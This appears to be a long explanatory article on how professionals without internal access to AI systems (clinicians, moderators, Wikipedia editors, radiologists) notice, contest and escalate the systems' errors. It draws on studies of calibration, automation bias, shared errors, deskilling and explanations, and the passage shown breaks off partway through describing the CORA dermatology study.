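# How Professionals Without Access to an AI Model Find, Contest and Correct Its Errors

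## Who oversees a model they cannot inspect, and what they can see

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks the system's output before it takes effect or soon after. Hospitals, online platforms, newsrooms and welfare offices tend to give this job to people who know the subject. For example, a doctor checks a drafted clinical note, and an experienced moderator checks a removed post. These people usually did not help build the system and have no practical way to look inside it. They have to work out from its outputs whether it has gone wrong, what to do about the case in front of them, and how to get the system changed.

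On Wikipedia's list of recent changes, a red dot beside an edit means "very likely damaging", and orange and yellow dots mark lower ranges. The colour depends on a score between 0 and 1, which is a machine-learning model's estimate of the probability that the edit does damage. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker studied this display on 23 language editions in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020). Editors see the colour, the edit, the contributor's username or IP address and whether that contributor has a profile page, but the list does not show the score or the cut-off that turned the dot red. The cut-offs differed between languages and changed over time. None of this is secret. The scoring service's code and training data are public, as Halfaker and Geiger explain in *ORES* (2020), but most editors lack the engineering skill and free time to examine them.

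An ambient scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical record with a language model. After the visit, the doctor reads the draft, edits it and signs it. The doctor sees the whole draft and remembers the visit, but cannot see how the software produced a given sentence. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system, and a few were unsure what the tool drew on beyond the conversation. One complained that "it says something I don't even know where it took it from".

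The third case is a moderator reviewing a post that a classifier has removed. On Reddit, where volunteers do this work, the post waits in a review queue together with its author's name, the number of user reports and a little of the surrounding discussion. That is often too little. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators, and over 84% at least sometimes left the queue to look for more context. Reasons are scarce too: in logs from 24 Reddit communities, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, found an interpretable reason for only 594,000 of 3.7 million moderated comments. (The logs stop in November 2022, and the bots in them include simple word filters that moderators configure themselves and can look up. Reddit's own platform-wide spam detection is another matter.)

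A moderator may also never see some of the posts that most need human review. Platforms can use a model's confidence to decide which posts to send to moderators, but *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident on posts where people disagree more. If the model is highly confident on satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, the platform won't send those posts to a moderator.

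The editor, the doctor and the moderator are all *expert overseers*: people who know the subject matter, are expected to check an AI system's outputs, and did not build the system. They are usually called professionals, although Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's moderators are unpaid. They have *output-only access*, which means they see the system's outputs, and perhaps its inputs, but in practice not its weights (the numbers set during training), code, training data or settings. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as the hospital, and the *vendor* is the company that makes and maintains the system.

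Some errors are obvious to a clinician who reads the draft before signing it, even without access to the model. A Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic reports in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that its scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". Other errors are harder to spot. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which physicians found a draft that said a patient had diabetes when the patient did not. The sentence was grammatical and plausible, and it looked just like a true one. This is a *confident error*, a wrong output given with a high score or in fluent, unhedged language, so that nothing in its presentation warns the reader.

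### Calibration, with and without a number

Whether people should trust a high score depends on its *calibration*. A score is calibrated if it matches how often its prediction is true. For example, if a score for damaging edits is calibrated, nine in ten edits that score 0.9 are damaging. In symbols, with $C$ for the score and $Z=1$ when the prediction is true, $\Pr(Z=1\mid C=c)=c$ for every value $c$.

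*Fine-tune and finalize ORES score ranges for the Quality and Intent filters*, a 2016 thread on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, covers the choice of score cut-offs for flagging damaging edits on Wikipedia. A cut-off of about 0.846 would catch 30% of damaging edits, with a precision (the share of flagged edits that are damaging) of about 55%. If the scores were calibrated, precision would be about 85% or more, because every flagged edit scores at least 0.846. Instead, about 45 of every 100 flagged edits were *false positives*, good edits flagged by mistake, where a reader taking the scores at face value would expect about 15 at most. The 70% of damaging edits below the cut-off were *false negatives*, damaging edits that the system missed.

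A badly calibrated score can still be useful if it ranks worse edits above better ones. Designers can measure precision at each cut-off and choose labels to match, which is roughly how Wikipedia's coloured dots work. In TeBlunthuis and colleagues' counts, editors reverted about 85% of edits around the "very likely damaging" cut-off, 45% around "likely" and 13% around "maybe". These rates are imperfect measures of damage, because the same study found that a flag itself makes a revert more likely. For a newer model, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* sets out a plan for a single cut-off of 0.95 for every language, partly because separate cut-offs tuned for precision would be hard to maintain. An editor therefore cannot assume that the same label is right equally often in Finnish and Portuguese, for example.

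A system's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an overseer decide which answers to check. This happens, for example, when a system is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of case to distinguish calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. An overseer with limited time needs discrimination at least as much as calibration.

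The doctor's note has no confidence score, but its wording still conveys how certain each claim is. A colleague who later reads "possible disc herniation" will act differently from one who reads "disc herniation". Guo and colleagues' clinicians described drafts that lost this distinction, where a clinician would say "possibly" and the AI "writes it as if it's definitive". A note made only of flat assertions in effect gives every sentence a score of 1. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, so the note's overconfidence equals the share of its sentences that are wrong. The note also has no discrimination, because its true and false sentences read alike. Fluent text can therefore mislead as a high score does, and arguably more, since readers can at least see that a score is an estimate.

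Asking the model how sure it is helps less than one might hope. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the answer is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they do. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing despite reasonable accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* nevertheless found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy overall, and a tighter one in reasoning models. But on the one set of questions graded by difficulty, overconfidence was greater on harder questions, where an overseer would most want a warning.

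People who check a model's output risk *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. *Appropriate reliance* is the opposite, taking the system's advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts entirely unedited. This was often the right call, since physicians who graded 356 drafts in the pilot had no quality concerns about 68% of them. They also found invented content in 11.5% of the graded drafts and an error with potential for serious harm in 5.3%. These figures include only the errors that physicians noticed in their own patients' notes. Nobody compared the drafts with recordings, so the number of errors they missed is unknown.

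### The people on either side of the overseer

People affected by a decision, such as a contributor whose edit disappears or a user who loses an account, may know things the overseer does not, including what they meant. But they can only ask for a different outcome, and someone else, if anyone, decides whether to listen. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users whose accounts Meta's AI wrongly deleted often had only more AI to appeal to. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays Meta's reply to later criticism from its own staff, which was that the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers in its latest tests and that people can appeal. Both claims can be true, because a lower average error rate helps users as a whole but does not restore an account that was wrongly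 banned.

An auditor knows less about the particular case but has more access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs, from white-box access to its inner workings and outside-the-box access to documentation, data and the developer's own test results. The kind of access matters particularly for judging a model's confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state in words is almost unrelated to it. White-box access lets an auditor recover that signal, which a doctor who has only the model's draft cannot do.

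Black-box access is the weakest access to a trained model that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) considers, but many overseers have less. A black-box auditor chooses the inputs and can repeat a query many times with one word changed. A doctor checking an AI-drafted visit note gets one draft of one visit, and cannot rerun the conversation without the spouse in the room to see whether the error goes away. But the doctor was at the visit and knows what the patient said.

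### From an error to a correction

Clinicians studied by Guo and colleagues reported that an AI scribe had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. *Detection* here is the doctor noticing that this particular note is wrong. *Override* is replacing the system's output with one's own decision in a single case, here by striking out the transplant before signing. If someone else controls the decision, the expert must rely on *contestation*, which is giving that person reasons to reverse it.

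The record is now right, but the scribe hasn't changed. To do more than fix the record, the doctor has to report the error. This is *escalation*, which means passing a suspected error to someone with more information or authority. *Diagnosis* means working out what kind of error it is, how often it happens and what probably causes it. For example, the software may confuse speakers whenever a third person is in the room. The doctor may suspect this before reporting the error, but often only someone who sees many reports can tell. *Correction* is a change to the system or how it is used that stops the error from recurring. The vendor might improve how the software separates voices, or the hospital might have doctors say aloud whose history they are discussing.

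Most errors are never acted on, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors, and its overseers notice 40% of them and report 10% of those. If somebody diagnoses half of the reported errors, and the vendor or deployer acts on half of the diagnoses, only 10 of the 1,000 errors lead to action.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Errors remaining | Largest possible gain from perfecting this stage alone |
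|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 40% | 400 | 2.5 times |
| Reported | 10% | 40 | 10 times |
| Diagnosed | 50% | 20 | 2 times |
| Acted on | 50% | 10 | 2 times |

Ten errors in 1,000 lead to a fix. The last column is one divided by the share that gets through. If overseers noticed every error, 25 would lead to a fix, which is the most that better training or interfaces could achieve by improving detection alone. If overseers instead reported every error they noticed, 100 would lead to a fix. Doubling the share noticed or the share reported has the same effect, but reporting has more room to improve because so few of the noticed errors are reported now.

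The calculation assumes that each share stays the same when another changes, which may not be true. If the people who diagnose reports can handle only 20 of them, 400 reports produce the same ten fixes as 40 did, plus a backlog. In medicine, the least is also known about the later stages. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI and found that they consistently recommend monitoring systems after deployment, but that thresholds for acting and corrective responses are weakly standardised and mature evidence from routine care is sparse.

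The table does not include overrides. The overseers in the example could correct all 400 of the errors they noticed, far more than ten, and that is what matters for the patients concerned. But an override corrects only one case. If a fault produces 50 errors a month, fixing it prevents 600 over the following year, including those that no overseer would have noticed.

A common fault also has more chances to reach somebody who can fix it. With the invented shares, each occurrence has a 1% chance of leading to a fix. If those chances are independent, a fault that occurs 100 times has a 63% chance of being fixed ($1-0.99^{100}$), and a fault that occurs five times has about a 5% chance, however much harm each occurrence does.

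## How experts notice a wrong answer that looks right

Nothing in a confident error shows that it is wrong, so an expert can notice it only by comparing the output with something else, such as a memory of the visit, a line in the patient's record or a sense of how such cases usually go. Detection therefore depends on what information the expert has that the model lacked, and on how much work the comparison takes. It also depends on whether the expert and the model tend to make mistakes on the same cases, because an expert who would have made the same mistake has no correct answer to compare it with.

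### What the expert knows, and what checking costs

The doctor who struck out the spouse's transplant had been in the room. A scribe works from sound, so its input lacks anything the doctor saw or felt during the examination unless somebody said it aloud. Experts in other fields have similar advantages. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that child-welfare call screeners were less likely to follow risk scores that a software fault had miscalculated.

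Experts can use what they already know almost instantly, but looking something up takes time. A check is worthwhile on average when $p\,d\,L > c$, where $p$ is the chance that a statement is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ is the harm this would prevent, and $c$ is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as $L$. A confidently stated error gives the reader no reason to assign it a higher $p$, so the reader can't tell which statements to check.

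When errors are rare, checking everything takes a lot of time for each one found. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) reports that clinicians who annotated 12,999 sentences of model-written medical text found invented content in 1.47% of them. At that rate, a doctor would look up about 68 sentences for each invention found. If each lookup took 15 seconds, that would be 17 minutes of work per invention, which is a lot for a tool that hospitals buy to save time.

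Even ordinary review can use up the time that drafting saves. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors either edited a model's drafts or wrote from scratch, using simulated patient records. Editing a discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one, though the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes less to half a minute more. Editing a referral took longer than writing one. A doctor who has to save time will probably do it by reading less closely, and Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite earlier work in which automation bias grew with the complexity of verification. (A citation in the draft lowers the cost only for readers who open it.)

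Clinicians' edits suggest that they do make the easy comparisons. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with the final notes and found that, in the passages clinicians rewrote, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. A doctor who remembers being unsure can restore "possible" to a diagnosis without looking anything up. But the study covers only edited passages, so it can't show how many overconfident sentences clinicians left unchanged.

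### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for objecting

To measure how well experts detect errors, researchers have to know in advance which outputs are wrong. They also have to count how often experts object to right outputs, because someone who objected to everything would catch every error without telling right outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, covers both with two rates. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that the expert objects to, and the *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of right outputs that the expert objects to.

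Suppose that every output raises some amount of doubt in the expert's mind. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the expert objects whenever the doubt passes a certain level. That level is the expert's *threshold* for objecting. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the average doubt that wrong outputs raise and the average doubt that right ones raise, in standard deviations. If both follow bell curves of the same width,

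$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. An expert with a $d'$ of zero objects to right and wrong outputs equally often. An expert who lowers the threshold gets more hits and more false alarms, and sensitivity stays the same.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran an experiment that provides both rates. Their system uses a language model to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten such qualities without help. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with ones that were off by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors met their standard for a fair test. The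 raters knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as an objection, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the system's correct scores. That gives

$$d' = z(0.44) - z(0.10) = -0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13.$$

The study also reports that raters agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score 77% of the time. With a $d'$ of 1.13, the simple model predicts 79%, so it fits reasonably well. The raters caught 51% of scores that were too generous but 40% of those that were too harsh. They also caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

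In the experiment, about a quarter of the scores under test were wrong, and about 59% of the raters' objections were justified. Deployed systems are usually wrong less often. If 5% of 1,000 outputs were wrong, experts with the same hit and false-alarm rates would object to 22 of the 50 errors and to 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so only 19% of their objections would be justified. The 28 errors they missed would make up 3.2% of the outputs they accepted, compared with 5% before anyone checked.

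Asking the experts to be stricter makes them object more readily, but it doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table below holds $d'$, the measure of that ability, at 1.13 and varies only how readily they object.

| Share of correct outputs they object to | Errors caught, of 50 | Unjustified objections, of 950 | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
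| 2% | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| 10% | 22 | 95 | 19% |
| 30% | 36 | 285 | 11% |
| 56% | 45 | 532 | 8% |

To catch nine in ten errors, these experts would have to object to more than half of the system's correct answers. A department that receives their objections would soon learn that most are mistaken, and might stop reading them. To catch more errors without raising more false objections, experts need higher sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. That requires giving them more information or making answers easier to check.

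The 44% figure is probably too high for everyday work. The raters had instructions to verify and not to copy, every planted error was large, and the researchers left out errors that nobody could check from the video alone. The calculation for 1,000 outputs also assumes that experts stay equally alert when errors are rare. On the other hand, teaching quality is partly a matter of taste. The raters agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the system's scores, so some of the "misses" may be defensible opinions. A single researcher who had seen the system's comments set the reference scores, although the 77% figure barely changed when Dong and colleagues set them in other ways.

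The same experiment separates noticing an error from acting on it. The raters revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the system's score was a planted error and in 17% where it was correct, so they often recognised a bad score and left their own unchanged. That was often sensible, because they had already recorded their own scores and could reject the system's by keeping them. When they revised after a planted error, 17% of the revisions moved towards it and away from the reference. By contrast, a drafted note goes into the record unless the doctor changes it, even if the doctor doubts it.

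### Additions, substitutions and omissions

A single detection rate hides large differences between kinds of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports an October 2026 trial at a paediatric emergency department. The trial randomised 153 children to discharge documents either assembled by staff from templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had model-drafted documents. Clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%).

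The numbers are small and come from one hospital, and the 22 cases may not be independent, because a model that misreads an abbreviation once may misread it repeatedly. Still, the gap is wide, and the clinicians were clearly reading the drafts, since they edited 48 of the 58. Nobody rated any discrepancy in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential, and families in both groups understood their documents about equally well, so the trial is better evidence about what reviewers notice than about harm to patients.

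An unsupported addition, such as a symptom nobody mentioned, is easy to spot because the doctor won't remember it, and the doctor can delete it without working out what should replace it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it puts a plausible medical term where the reader expects one. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. A doctor who knows what the abbreviation meant may read the intended term into the sentence without noticing the one on the page. To catch the error, the doctor has to check the original shorthand and the patient's history, though nothing in the sentence prompts this.

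Omissions are even harder to notice, because there is no wrong sentence to doubt. The reader has to think of what should be there or check each item in the source against the draft. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians looked for omissions in model-written summaries by reading the full source alongside each one and highlighting the important sentences that were missing, which is work a summary is normally meant to save.

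Omissions are also common. Pimenta gives an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the rate for invented content. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) describes an older test in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries left out relevant clinical information, 42% contained invented content and 10% contained inaccuracies. Current models are better, but that improvement doesn't make the remaining omissions easier to see. In comments quoted by TechTarget, researchers who recently piloted AI-written discharge summaries say that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review" and did not alter immediate decisions. That may well be true for a physician who has just treated the patient. But physicians can miss errors they could have identified, as they did with the wrong abbreviations in the discharge trial.

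### Wrong advice in the reading room

Unlike someone checking a note, an expert reading an image can form a judgement from the same scan that the model used. Researchers can therefore test whether wrong advice displaces a right answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. For each one, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

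Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

A lung pathology trial seems at first to contradict this. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with a model's prediction and once without. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% without the prediction to 91.7% with it. Pathologists switched from a correct unassisted diagnosis to the model's wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%.

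That reassuring figure reflects the model's accuracy more than the pathologists' ability to catch its errors. The model was wrong in only 120 readings (2.3%), whereas Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong. In those 120 readings, the final diagnosis matched the model's error 93 times (77.5%) and was correct 26 times (21.7%). When the advice was wrong, specialists using a real and very accurate system did about as well as the less experienced radiologists had with a fake one.

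The pathologists probably went wrong for different reasons, though. Dratsch and colleagues chose which mammograms would carry a wrong suggestion, and these did not have to be difficult images. A real model tends to fail on hard cases. In 81 of the 93 matching readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so those errors did not replace a correct judgement.

This doesn't rule out automation bias among the pathologists. In at most 39 of the 120 readings with a wrong prediction was the pathologist right when working alone. These were the 12 readings in which the pathologist switched to a wrong answer and at most 27 others. So when the model was wrong and the pathologist was right alone, the pathologist gave up the right answer at least 31% of the time. The sample is small, but a rate like that would do serious harm if a system made more errors, whether from the start or after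 an update.

The comparison also shows a weakness in a common way of measuring automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. By that rule, all 93 of the pathologists' matching diagnoses would count, including the 81 where they had been wrong without the AI. Researchers need a reading made without the model to tell whether someone followed a bad suggestion or would have made the same mistake independently.

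Experience does not protect readers equally against every kind of software error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. False marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change. Older research on computer prompts in mammography, summarised by Roy and colleagues, found that prompts slightly raised the proportion of cancers that the weakest readers caught but lowered it by 14.5 percentage points for the six strongest. An experienced reader can dismiss a mark that is plainly false. But when the software fails to mark something, the missing mark may discourage a second look, and this affects strong readers more because they would have found more on their own.

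### When the expert would have made the same mistake

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that, in clinical oversight generally, a second reader adds safety only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. The 81 readings that both the pathologist and the model got wrong illustrate this. A hospital that knows only that its doctors are 90% accurate and its model is 92% accurate can't tell which of the other's mistakes either would catch.

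They propose that a hospital measure this before adopting a system. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without seeing the model's answers, the model works from the same information, and the hospital scores both against a reference standard. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the results look like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

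The model is wrong in 75 cases. The clinician would have been right alone in 60 of them, so a clinician relying on unaided judgement could catch at most 80% of the model's errors. If the two erred independently, both would be wrong in about 7 cases ($0.095 \times 0.075 \times 1{,}000$), and the clinician could catch at most about 90%. If all 75 of the model's errors fell among the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, the clinician could catch none of them, even though both would be as accurate as before.

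Data from the pathology trial allow a rough version of the same calculation. Working alone, the pathologists were wrong in 16.8% of readings. If their errors were independent of the model's, they would have been wrong in about 20 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong. They were wrong in at least 81, four times as many. Their unaided judgement could therefore have caught at most 39 of the model's 120 errors. The final diagnosis was right in 26 of the 120 readings, so more vigilance could have corrected perhaps a dozen more. Correcting the others would have required something neither the pathologists nor the model had, such as another stain or a colleague who reads difficult slides differently.

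Shared errors are a serious problem for oversight that relies on disagreement to flag mistakes. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending a case to an independent second clinician when the clinician and the model differ. This is sensible for the 140 cases in their example where only one of the two is wrong. In the other 15, both are wrong, and if they give the same wrong answer, nobody asks for a second opinion.

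Experts and AI models probably make some of the same errors almost everywhere, partly because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than chance predicted, and a 2024 study in which the breast lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. Language models also learn from text that clinicians wrote, and may pick up the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. Even so, a human may be a better check on a model than a second model. Amoei and colleagues also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other.

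An expert may catch a model's error that they would have made themselves if working alone, because judging a proposed answer can be easier than producing one, and an unexpected answer may prompt them to reread the record. The claim that a check helps "only" where errors do not overlap is therefore a little too strong, since it assumes the expert brings to the check exactly what they would have brought to the case alone. A model can also help people catch their own errors. One video in the EduPanel study placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters accepted this when they worked alone, and one said they lacked the subject knowledge to judge it. The model flagged the mistake, and a rater could then have confirmed it with a textbook.

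Clinicians and a model that make few of the same errors when tested separately may share more of them in daily use. Amoei and colleagues report a randomised trial in which physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Clinicians can also influence the model. In another trial, a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's, which keeps their opinion independent and leaves evidence of it.

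The proposed audit would be hard for most hospitals to carry out. It would reject a system if shared errors exceeded 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in the proposal's example, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few departments can establish the right answer for 20,000 cases, let alone repeat the work after each update. A smaller audit could still reveal a large overlap in errors like the one in the pathology trial.

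### Loss of skill

Working with AI may change an expert's own ability, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to point out polyps. They looked only at procedures done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

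The study was observational, so changes in patient mix or workload may explain part of the fall, and three months is too short to tell whether it would last. If the cause was loss of skill, it affected experienced specialists quickly. A hospital would also have difficulty detecting such a loss, because doctors who always work with the software produce no unaided results to compare. Their ability to catch its misses could decline while the combined detection rate stayed high.

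## What explanations, citations and confidence scores do to expert judgement

To help experts judge its answers, an AI system may mark the part of a scan that influenced its answer, attach a confidence percentage, write out its reasons or link to a textbook. Experts generally want these tools. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

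### How the tools work

A *feature attribution* lists the parts of the input that pushed the system's score up or down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The software makes many altered copies of an input by removing parts of it, runs each copy through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores that come back. In symbols, it looks for the simple function $g$ that minimises

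$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's score for the altered copy $z$, and $\pi(z)$ is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of features in $g$ keeps the explanation short.

Ribeiro and his co-authors illustrate this with a patient who sneezes, has a headache and reports no fatigue, and for whom a model predicts flu. Suppose the model gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

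| What the model receives | Flu score |
|---|---|
| Sneeze, headache, no fatigue | 0.80 |
| Headache, no fatigue | 0.45 |
| Sneeze, no fatigue | 0.60 |
| Sneeze, headache | 0.90 |

The weighted sum that fits these scores is $g = 0.35 + 0.35\,s + 0.20\,h - 0.10\,n$, where $s$, $h$ and $n$ are 1 if the record includes the sneeze, the headache and the lack of fatigue, respectively. The doctor sees "sneeze +0.35, headache +0.20, no fatigue −0.10". These weights accurately describe what changed the model's score, but the doctor already knew about all three findings and still doesn't know whether the patient has flu.

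Real uses of LIME need far more than four copies, and the software chooses them at random, so the explanation is an estimate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. LIME doesn't need the model's weights, but it must query the model thousands of times, which an overseer who can see only its outputs usually can't do. In practice, experts see whatever explanation the vendor built in.

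For an image, LIME hides patches instead of symptoms, and the patches that raise the score most form a *heat map*. Other methods calculate heat maps from the network's internal workings. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026) cautions that some of these maps change a lot when the image changes slightly, and that others cover a broad region and miss the fine structures a dermatologist would look for.

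A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If the flu model's cut-off were 0.5, one counterfactual would be "without the sneeze, the prediction would not have been flu". *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which counterfactual images scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the 118 participants were not experts, and none of those measures shows whether people caught more errors.

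Unlike a confidence score, a *written rationale* gives reasons, but a language model generates them in the same way as the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the reasoning a model writes down may not match the process that produced its answer, and that users often see only a summary of that reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model.

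Linked sources come from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a library for relevant passages, gives them to a language model and shows them beside the answer. The links help only people who read them, and Lack and co-authors cite research that found fewer than 1% of searchers click through to a source from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

### Agreeing more and judging better

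An explanation can make experts more willing to accept a system's answers, or it can make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection theory, the first effect is a higher threshold for objecting and the second is greater sensitivity. Either can improve accuracy. For example, if a doctor is right 80% of the time and a system is right 90% of the time, an explanation that persuaded the doctor to accept every answer would raise the doctor's accuracy to 90%, even though the doctor would no longer catch any of the system's errors.

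A trial can distinguish the two effects only if it includes wrong advice and reports the results for it separately, which many trials don't do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found increases in trust and confidence, but this doesn't show that the trust was deserved. Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, people trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

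*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured separately how often participants followed correct advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. Adding written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations improved performance overall, but there was no sign that they helped participants tell good advice from bad.

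### Citations in the CORA study

Citations look more promising, because the reader can compare them with the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a retrieval-augmented system for dermatology. For the study's questions, CORA searched clinical guidelines and a textbook, and searched again when it rated the results insufficient.

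Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked each passage as supporting that answer or not, and kept or changed their own choice. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences so that nobody would miss them, and hid the names of the sources so that prestige would not sway anyone. They did not mention in the invitation that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

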